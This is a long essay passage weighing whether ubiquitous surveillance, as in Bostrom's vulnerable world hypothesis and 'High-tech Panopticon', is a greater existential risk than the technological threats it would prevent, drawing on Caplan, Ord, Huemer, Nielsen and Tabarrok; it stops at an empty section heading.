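# Whether ubiquitous surveillance is a greater existential risk than the threats it prevents

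## The question and the terms it uses

Ubiquitous surveillance means continuous, real-time monitoring of nearly everyone's actions, close enough to stop a forbidden act before the person completes it. No state has built such a system. Philosophers and economists argue about it because of two fears. One is that technology will eventually let a few people destroy civilization, and that only this kind of monitoring could reliably stop them. The other is that whoever controlled the monitoring could use it to impose a permanent tyranny on humanity. The question is whether such a system would remove more danger to humanity's future than it would add.

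In 2000, before the technology for ubiquitous surveillance existed, the journalist Robert Wright asked his readers whether they would rather live without fear of a biological attack or without fear that international inspectors might search their freezers for anthrax. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls it best-case thinking, because a world government strong enough to send the inspectors might decay into totalitarianism. He suggests that preventing totalitarianism may conflict with preventing the other great catastrophes.

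Each side concedes that the danger the other warns of is real. Caplan grants that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the best-known argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), grants that building a surveillance system creates a risk of totalitarianism even if its builders never intend to use it that way. So the two sides mostly disagree about how likely each disaster is, how much surveillance would change those odds, and how permanent the loss would be in either case.

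### How a tyranny can be an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines existential risks as threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. "Potential" covers everything that people and their descendants might still do and become, over a future that could last far longer than history has so far. Human extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an arrangement that left billions of people alive but permanently kept them from any future worth having.

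In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome humanity gets locked into. The three outcomes are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which humans survive without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization survives, but in a form so bad that the future holds little or nothing of value.

Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to a summary of his scheme on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some people want an "enforced" one and most people want a "desired" one. A permanent tyranny is enforced, because the rulers want it and most of the ruled do not but cannot escape. Ord takes the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can grow to imperial size while keeping extreme control over its citizens,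 though he thinks it is unclear whether either man had the means to make a regime truly lasting.

Ord counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if humanity's entry into it was the turning point at which almost all chance of a good future disappeared. The regime need not last for millions of years, and escape from it need not be impossible, but when it ends, humanity is more likely to collapse or go extinct than to recover. A dystopia that lasted until some outside force destroyed humanity would therefore count. If it ended with humanity's prospects intact, it would be a dark age, however cruel, and Ord would not call it an existential catastrophe. An early edition of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reprints Ord's passage on how long such a regime must last.

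Extinction is irreversible by definition, but a tyranny might end, so people who say that surveillance threatens an existential catastrophe have more to argue than they sometimes notice. They have to argue both that surveillance could produce a tyranny and that the tyranny would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

### Stable totalitarianism and value lock-in

Totalitarianism is a narrower term than dictatorship. Caplan reserves it for governments that try to remake human behaviour, turning ordinarily selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. He borrows a checklist from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the armed forces and the means of communication, and central command of the economy. Authoritarian governments, which want obedience but otherwise leave people more or less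 alone, have historically been quite durable, while the main totalitarian ones have not. Nazi rule lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax its control soon after Mao's death.

Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that escapes this pattern and lasts for many centuries or without end. Writers define it differently. Caplan, when estimating its probability, defined it as a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. A later edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives the duration as centuries or millennia in one place and as many millennia or perpetuity in another. It also includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country and never takes over the rest of the world. Such a regime would condemn a substantial fraction of humanity, though the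 whole future might not be lost. None of these definitions quite matches Ord's test, and a regime could last more than a thousand years and still turn out to have been a dark age.

Totalitarianism is also less closely tied to surveillance than the word suggests. Caplan thinks better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but probably wouldn't, on its own, make a totalitarian regime last longer. The early edition of 80,000 Hours' profile says instead that it could greatly help such regimes persist.

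Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. Stable totalitarianism is the most obvious way to get there, but terror is not essential. Caplan mentions that psychiatric drugs or genetic engineering might produce a docile population that wants to do whatever its government asks, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Such a regime could do without most of the brutality, and in Ord's terms it might be a desired dystopia. Stable totalitarianism could also exist without value lock-in. Caplan observes that totalitarian leaders tend to drift from remaking human nature towards keeping control, so a regime might in principle survive for a thousand years while its official doctrine changed beyond recognition and its subjects became no freer.

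### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument on the other side starts from Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

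That condition is roughly the world as it stands, and Bostrom gives it three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which is the capacity to stop individuals and small groups before they carry out an illegal act. The standard he has in mind is severe. A state would have to make such acts virtually impossible, at least where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of them.
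2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely on perceived self-interest, such as money, power or comfort. A few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

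Political scientists have long described relations between states as anarchic. Bostrom's term also covers the partial anarchy inside well-run countries. Every such country forbids murder and tries to prevent it, but murders still happen. Societies can tolerate that failure rate as long as one person can do only limited damage, but they could not if each failure destroyed a city.

Ubiquitous surveillance would mainly address the first feature. It would do much less about governments that threaten one another, or about a government that refuses to monitor its own citizens, so Bostrom pairs it with stronger global governance. But global governance is what worries Caplan. In a chapter summary published by Econlib (2005), he names movement towards world government as the great political danger.

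Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He declines to judge whether more surveillance would be good overall. The later edition of 80,000 Hours' profile says it is a mistake to read the paper as a plea for a global surveillance state, as other writers sometimes do, and the paper's text supports that assessment.

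Bostrom's definition of "devastation of civilization" complicates the comparison because it includes events from which civilization might recover. He means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that, as a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. If civilization rebuilt after a loss of either size in Bostrom's definition, the event would not have been an existential catastrophe.

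Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction. He also describes a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, but puts it aside because he wants to know when a disaster is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and a disaster well short of extinction can be. That suits his purpose, but someone who then weighs his hypothesis against a tyranny without end is comparing a disaster that humanity might survive and recover from with one that is permanent by definition. Critics of surveillance make the reverse mistake when they point to the crimes of the twentieth-century regimes, most of which fell or moderated within decades. Recoverable disasters should be compared with tyrannies that end, and permanent losses with other permanent losses. A surveillance system could easily be better than the threats it prevents on one of these comparisons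 and worse on the other.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what sufficient monitoring might look like, Bostrom wrote a short vignette and called it the "High-tech Panopticon". (The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch any inmate.)

Everyone in the vignette wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. As the feed arrives, software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing. When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector,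 a police unit or a drone. A wearer who refuses to stop after repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The system Bostrom describes has privacy protections. It automatically blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can withhold faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers watch the freedom officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom sketches an alternative in which the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least 10 per cent of them think it deserves a closer look. He offers these details as illustration, and he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that the same equipment could be put to other uses. The vignette assumes that the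 safeguards work, and whether real ones would is a separate question.

Bostrom calculated in 2019 that monitoring the entire world population would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Existing surveillance covers only some people, or some part of what they do. The vignette builds on devices already in use: ankle tags that some countries offer as an alternative to prison, police body cameras, trackers that parents give to children, and mobile phones. Police typically use camera footage and phone records after a crime, or to follow somebody they already suspect. Some monitoring is preventive but narrow, as when American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have to vet the employees who get access to them. The Panopticon would watch people whom nobody suspects, judge their actions as they happen, and have someone ready to intervene. It would also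 bypass encryption, since a camera at the neck can capture what its wearer types and reads.

The gap between the two could shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom thinks gradual drift is one plausible route, with consumer convenience, profitable tracking and public anger over particular crimes each justifying a little more monitoring until only a small step remains. He also raises the possibility of building the full capability in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency. Critics call the danger here "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that a later ruler could switch a system built for limited use to total control. Capture is the broader term for people taking control of a surveillance system, whether by force, by law or by slow drift, and using it for their own ends.

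### Who has taken up the question since 2008

The literature is small, and much of it approaches the question from one side. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom presented the considerations in favour of surveillance and, by his own account, said almost nothing about the downsides. Ord grouped enforced dystopia with extinction in 2020, and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the lock-in of values in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Several others whom 80,000 Hours lists came to the subject through artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe names "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, while Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have examined how feasibly a ruler could use AI to entrench long-term control. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann have written on the risks from malevolent individuals, and the technologist Vitalik Buterin has argued for speeding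 up technologies that protect people without giving power to a central authority.

Fewer sources try to weigh the two risks directly against each other. The early edition of 80,000 Hours' profile says its authors are unsure whether the added safety from threats such as advanced bioweapons is worth the risk to political freedom. The later edition says its authors are still unsure how to make this trade-off and know of nobody who works entirely on stable totalitarianism.

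## The case that an unmonitored world is the greater risk

The case for ubiquitous surveillance begins with technologies that nobody has invented yet. Bostrom never sets it out as a numbered argument, but the parts of his paper that bear on surveillance come to this:

1. If technological development continues, somebody will eventually discover a way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction with skills and materials that are easy to get.
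2. Among billions of people, some would use the discovery, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.
3. Giving up dangerous research, restricting materials and information, deterring attackers and changing people's motives would each leave some of these discoveries uncontrolled.
4. States could control most of them by watching everyone closely enough to intercept an attack while somebody was still preparing it.

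If all four claims hold, humanity has a reason to build the monitoring. Bostrom offers the claim about future technology only as a hypothesis, and he says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. In the actual history, the physicist Leo Szilard read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and why, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever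 had one.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would have wanted to keep the secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced the American government to ban nuclear research, physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered about the reason. Some of them would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have found it independently. The government might then have tried to remove the materials, but broken glass is everywhere and people would have hidden their batteries. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, harsh surveillance comes anyway, but only after many cities have been destroyed. The survivors live without glass or electricity, under informers, police raids and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing the wrong objects.

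A weapon need not be quite that easy to make to threaten civilization. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. But if the same team could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

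Bostrom also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would not respond to deterrence. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Some would act from ideological hatred or revenge, others from delusion, and a few to see what would happen. Several hundred people acting separately would be enough if each destroyed one city. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and Bostrom gives no data for it.

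### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks several milder remedies are worth having. His complaint is that none of them works against every technology of this kind.

Ending technological development would work, but it would mean stopping invention almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on existential risk, reject the value judgement behind that label. They point out that definitions like Bostrom's count a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major new technology as an existential risk, just like nuclear extinction, and they suspect that most people would find this strange. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, also questions whether anyone has to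 assume that development will continue. A reader who agrees with these critics has an option that Bostrom rules out, but would still have to explain how humanity could stop inventing.

A selective version, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, is easier to defend. It slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This would delay the danger but not solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

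Restricting materials has helped limit nuclear weapons because the key ingredients are rare, but it would fail wherever the ingredients were already in every home. Censoring a discovery cannot prevent a second scientist from making it. Deterrence does not stop people who accept capture or death, even when capture is certain.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk from easily used weapons only slightly. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce it by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the true number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. That range covers nearly four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers saves civilization only if the full number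 would have been enough to devastate it and half would not. Those cases span a factor of two, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is roughly 8 per cent of the range. If one attacker could kill everyone, the residual would have to shrink to zero.

### Which dangers surveillance would address

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
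|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" | Ubiquitous surveillance in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from actions that are each slightly harmful | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement, with surveillance in some cases |
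| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment destroys the planet | Greater caution, if everyone exercises it |

A government that watches its citizens perfectly may still launch a first strike. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Surveillance might make disarmament treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that the net effect would be harmful.

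Pollution builds up slowly, so states can usually punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Close monitoring would matter more if some invention made organized crime or mob violence spread much faster than it does now.

Hidden dangers can come from people who mean no harm. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. Nine years earlier, the Manhattan Project had relied on a calculation that correctly showed a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Requiring everyone to wear a camera would not have caught an error in either calculation.

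Surveillance would need global governance even to stop individuals. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without monitoring would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other states would have grounds for complaint, and an effective global institution could compel the state to comply. In theory, he adds, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He thinks that with both surveillance and global governance, humanity could withstand most vulnerabilities and safely continue its research. But no country could opt out, so a person who wanted to escape the monitoring would have nowhere to go.

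### Huemer, and Persson and Savulescu

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, reached a similar position from the opposite political direction. Until recently he had known of no very strong argument against libertarianism, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he presents one that he finds hard to answer.

If humanity lasts another million years, with an average population of eight billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A decision that carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century would then mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives, although most people would dismiss a risk that small.

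Huemer then points to three features he sees in nearly every technological advance. Technology becomes more potent, so its users can achieve larger effects. It becomes more efficient, so those effects take less money, time and expertise. And it remains "pervertable", because a tool that can do great good can usually do great harm. An advanced and affordable device for genetic engineering might let an amateur design a kitten, or a virus as transmissible as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If these trends continue far enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and Huemer thinks humanity would be gone the next day. He assumes that people are diverse, not that they are generally wicked, and that among eight billion of them somebody will think destroying the world is a good idea.

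Huemer considers three responses. The first, tight control of particular technologies, has worked so far because there have been few to control, but nobody can foresee every future weapon. The second, defensive technology, has the same weakness, and he believes defence usually costs more than attack. His example is Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would simply build more missiles. The third is to monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials, so that others can intervene at once. He also lists a fourth, "a better alternative", which he leaves blank for readers to fill in.

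Huemer admits that the title exaggerates. He defends an intrusive state, but he does not want concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government. His claim about technology is stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom leaves open whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, while Huemer thinks one is the logical result of current trends.

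One of Huemer's readers mentioned that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a very similar argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The reader says they want moral enhancement as well as massive surveillance, so that fewer people would want to do evil. He gives genetic alteration as an example and calls the idea very speculative. Bostrom cites the book for the more modest hope that slightly kinder people might cooperate better and so support stronger institutions. Huemer doubts that any such change could go far enough. He tells another reader that evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet some still kill themselves or choose celibacy. Every culture teaches people not to murder, and murders still happen. Training and biology can make an act rare, but that would not be enough if each of eight billion people could destroy the world. On that view, moral enhancement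 might supplement surveillance but could not replace it.

### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom also expects everyday benefits. If the High-tech Panopticon worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime, and states could spend less on police, courts and prisons and impose milder sentences. People might trust strangers more, which would make new kinds of business and social life possible. His figure of $140 per person per year comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. If the technology becomes that cheap, he thinks the savings on ordinary law enforcement would plausibly exceed the cost.

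The evidence for these benefits is thin. Huemer, too, associates surveillance with low crime, citing the Soviet bloc. A reader whose parents had travelled there replied that they saw almost no violence or theft of personal property, but an enormous amount of bribery and pilfering from the state. This is one family's recollection, but it suggests that people under surveillance may change which crimes they commit. Brewer suspects that trust would lose some of its value once surveillance made it the default.

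Bostrom says his analysis provides a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in favour but can be outweighed. He does not judge whether these policies are desirable overall, since that depends on considerations outside the paper. His case for stronger policing covers only the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. His case for stronger global governance covers the ability to solve coordination problems between states when failure would devastate civilization. He says it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in biotechnology, such as background checks in some laboratories, stricter checks on customers by suppliers, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine.

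Many people have taken Bostrom to be recommending more. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that he considers mass government surveillance necessary to prevent humanity's destruction. Cremer and Kemp accuse the field's dominant approach, which they trace to Bostrom's early papers, of advocating dangerous ways to reduce risk. They write that his paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". A defender of Bostrom called this description misleading because it leaves out his qualifications. Others replied that what matters is how readers understand such a paper, whatever its author intended.

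After a TED talk in Vancouver, Bostrom told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the proposal carries "massive risks". The article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, also reports that he argued in favour of the proposal.

Bostrom's defenders are right about what the paper asserts. He says that surveillance would be necessary for general protection if the world is vulnerable, and he declines to say whether humanity should build it. But he published the paper in a policy journal, and the policy implications listed on its first page include the statement that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to deal with this type of invention. He ends by advising anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change may be the only general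 protection. *Democratising Risk*, in a later version (Cremer and Kemp 2024), uses the term "response risk" for the danger that the field will recommend responses that do more harm than good. The press coverage gives that worry some support, since it suggests that Bostrom's qualifications are easily lost.

### Whether the premises hold

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) defines the Friendly World Hypothesis as the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. He suspects that many technology enthusiasts take it for granted and have never argued for it.

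Nielsen's doubts come partly from how badly experts have misjudged what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion, about four trillion joules, would cost only around $50,000 if bought as electricity. Since the energy is so affordable, humanity's safety has depended on other obstacles to building nuclear weapons, which nobody could have predicted without knowing the physics.

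Nielsen then imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they had learned a lot of chemistry. At that point, anybody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

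One objection is that if there were a simple way to destroy everything, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen thinks this has some force against processes that occur at random in nature, but much less against inventions. In billions of years, random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. None of this shows that a black ball exists. Nielsen says the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology that might ever exist. This is a serious difficulty for Bostrom's argument, because its strength depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

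Brewer questions the claim that somebody would use the weapon, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe and that Bostrom's single category hides differences among them. Some groups would use mass destruction as a means to a political goal, and governments might bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer and, Brewer expects, less competent and less well connected. Only people with both the means and the motive matter, and terrible attacks keep not happening even though they already look feasible. Either such attacks are harder than they look, or the people who want them are less capable than feared, or existing precautions work better than they seem to.

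The best reply is that competence would not matter if the technology were easy enough to use. Brewer accepts that any sufficiently motivated person could act if the knowledge and the means became easily accessible. The present calm is evidence about weapons that are still difficult to make, but very little evidence about ones that an untrained person could assemble in an afternoon. Brewer also grants that if existing surveillance partly explains the calm, the case for expanding it becomes stronger. But the harms may not grow in proportion to the surveillance. Brewer worries that some of them, such as the risk of totalitarianism, appear only when surveillance becomes very widespread.

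Another objection is that the danger of a technology depends on what else is in place when it arrives. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building rules. Similarly, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity to it. On this view, a discovery becomes a black ball only if it arrives before the protections against it, and people have some influence over which comes first. Markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, so that companies have a financial reason to put safety first.

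Huemer would answer that defenders cannot prepare for weapons they have not imagined, and that destroying things is cheaper than protecting them. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, and Bostrom agrees that there may never be an adequate defence against them. It is less persuasive for disease, because an air filter can remove a pathogen that nobody foresaw, and Bostrom lists better filters among the technologies worth promoting. McNamara's remark was about the relative cost of missiles and interceptors, so it does not establish that attack will always be cheaper than defence.

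One of Huemer's readers suggested that civilization might keep growing as fast as the damage one person can do, since a prehistoric killer could murder a few members of a small tribe and a modern terrorist can murder thousands in a population of billions. Huemer concedes that a civilization spread over several planets would be very hard to destroy, but he worries that humanity seems much closer to technology that could kill everyone on Earth than to permanent settlements anywhere else.

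Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but would be extremely hesitant to accept the High-tech Panopticon. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is most promising. He also asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provably" means very strong safeguards, since nobody can mathematically prove how a government will behave. He observes that most surveillance systems have served the regime that built them and had little outside oversight, so he thinks designers still have many obvious improvements to try.

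## The case that the monitoring system is the greater risk

Critics who call the monitoring system the greater danger mostly assume that it would work. A government able to intercept people halfway through building a bomb could also intercept people halfway through organizing a general strike. No single writer sets out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. A system that can stop any forbidden act can stop any act of resistance, because the people who run it decide what to forbid.
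2. Given enough time, somebody will capture it.
3. If it covers the whole world, no outside power can undo the capture, and nobody living under the system can undo it either.
4. Humanity could survive most of the dangers that led it to build the system, or could protect itself from them in other ways.

If all four claims are true, building the system would replace dangers that humanity could recover from with one that it could not.

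The claim about resistance is almost true by definition. Bostrom wants states to be able to suppress only those acts that nearly everybody condemns, but a camera worn around the neck records a political meeting as clearly as a laboratory. Any limit would have to come from the law and from officers who refused bad orders. Such refusals might matter less in future. 80,000 Hours warns that autonomous weapons may give one person control of entire armies, without the need for soldiers willing to fire on a crowd.

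The claim that somebody will eventually capture the system rests partly on how a small yearly risk accumulates. A one-in-a-thousand chance of capture each year would add up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. But this assumes that the yearly chance never falls and that the system stays in place. One of Bostrom's defenders suggests that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, and that very strong monitoring of certain activities might be necessary only until it ends. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote an essay against Bostrom's paper, answers that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back, and he thinks Bostrom offers none.

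Past totalitarian regimes all eventually gave way to outside force, internal resistance or a gradual change in values, according to 80,000 Hours. If a regime ruled the whole world, there would be no outside force to remove it. The law professor Ilya Somin warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it, according to the summary of Somin (2017) in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, published by the Cato Institute. Both points are strongest against a single world government. If nearly two hundred governments each ran their own system, capturing one would not give someone control of the others. But Bostrom's scheme also requires a global authority strong enough to force every state to monitor its citizens, and that authority would be worth capturing too.

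### Caplan on the cure and the disease

Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the reason for a world government, which will then turn totalitarian. He says people who want the world's countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". In a 2008 post on Econlib, he quotes a passage from his chapter which says that the history of totalitarianism shows "moderation and inaction are underrated". He writes that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time, and that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged "total war" on it often choked off growth and starved.

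This is a good warning about political panics, but poverty is a weak analogy for extinction. A country can wait fifty years for growth to reduce poverty, but a pathogen could kill everyone in a few months. The historical record also makes inaction look safer than it is, because people can learn only from problems their societies survived. Caplan himself makes an exception for a threat that would otherwise doom humanity.

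Caplan is calm about nearly every risk in the book. Only nuclear war worries him, and he has never lost sleep over his own scenario of permanent tyranny. He values each life at $10 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people would be worth $70 billion. That sum leaves out everyone not yet born, and one of his readers objected that the end of civilization would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. Including those people makes both extinction and permanent tyranny look far worse, so it doesn't settle which he should fear more.

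Caplan's readers had already argued about world government in the comments on his 2005 Econlib summary. One thought some form of it was inevitable, so people should plan a democratic one. He expected this to be safer than an empire that arose by accident, partly because a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. Another replied that governments already disregard their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The argument about enemies is weaker for a government that exists to stop hidden terrorists, because its rulers could always point to an enemy and ordinary citizens could not check whether the threat was real.

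### Tabarrok on what a global state would do

Most critics appeal to liberty or privacy. Tabarrok leaves these aside because he expects readers who care about existential risk to think that a vast future outweighs them. He argues that a global surveillance state would increase existential risk, which is a reason to oppose it even for someone who cares about nothing else.

Tabarrok borrows the concept of instrumental convergence from the study of artificial intelligence. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as power. A government with a mandate to prevent catastrophe must first stay in office, so even sincere rulers would have a reason to crush dissent, find scapegoats and hold back any invention that might enrich a rival group. Tabarrok compares them to Europe's feudal dynasties, which were stable until merchants and industrialists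 grew rich enough to demand political influence. A world government that learned from their example would prefer a static economy. The result would be "permanent stagnation", which Bostrom himself counts as an existential catastrophe.

The other idea is alignment, meaning whether a powerful agent pursues the goals people wanted it to. Tabarrok thinks Bostrom confuses a government that could reduce risk with one that would. Existing states could stop subsidizing wasteful farming, but nearly all continue because the subsidies benefit small, politically active groups. A world government would spread the cost of such favours over even more taxpayers, so each voter would have even less reason to pay attention. Bostrom does say effective global governance would make some problems between states trivial to solve. But as a commenter on the essay pointed out, a solution can be trivial and still not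 happen, so Bostrom may not have made this mistake. Tabarrok's broader point still holds, because the case for surveillance depends on a government actually using its power to prevent catastrophes.

Tabarrok also expects the rulers to look for dangerous technologies themselves. They would want better weapons than anyone who might rebel, and Bostrom mentions that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break away. The same government would prevent everyone else from developing defences.

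As historical evidence, Tabarrok notes that in many of the deadliest events on record, states killed or starved people inside their own borders. Caplan writes in his 2008 chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, that over 100 million civilians died at the hands of such governments in the twentieth century. Tabarrok admits that none of the events he has in mind quite reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. He thinks a global state might reach it, since at least 15 per cent of people would probably resent its controls and it might execute those who resisted.

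Caplan's next observation makes this less likely. He says that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep those governments in power, and that its main function was to remake human behaviour. Rulers who could see everything and wanted only to stay in power might need to kill very few people. One of Tabarrok's commenters similarly argued that a state with very powerful AI would have no reason to execute dissenters who posed no threat to it. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's paper does not assume such a state. If the commenter is right, though, the existential danger would come less from massacres than from stagnation and the impossibility of removing the rulers, neither of which can be estimated well from twentieth-century death tolls.

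Tabarrok thinks moderate international policing of nuclear weapons and a few other technologies could bring easy gains, but he worries about who would obey the rules. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted to make fuel for power stations would comply, while North Korea might not.

### Hobson and Corry on acting for humanity

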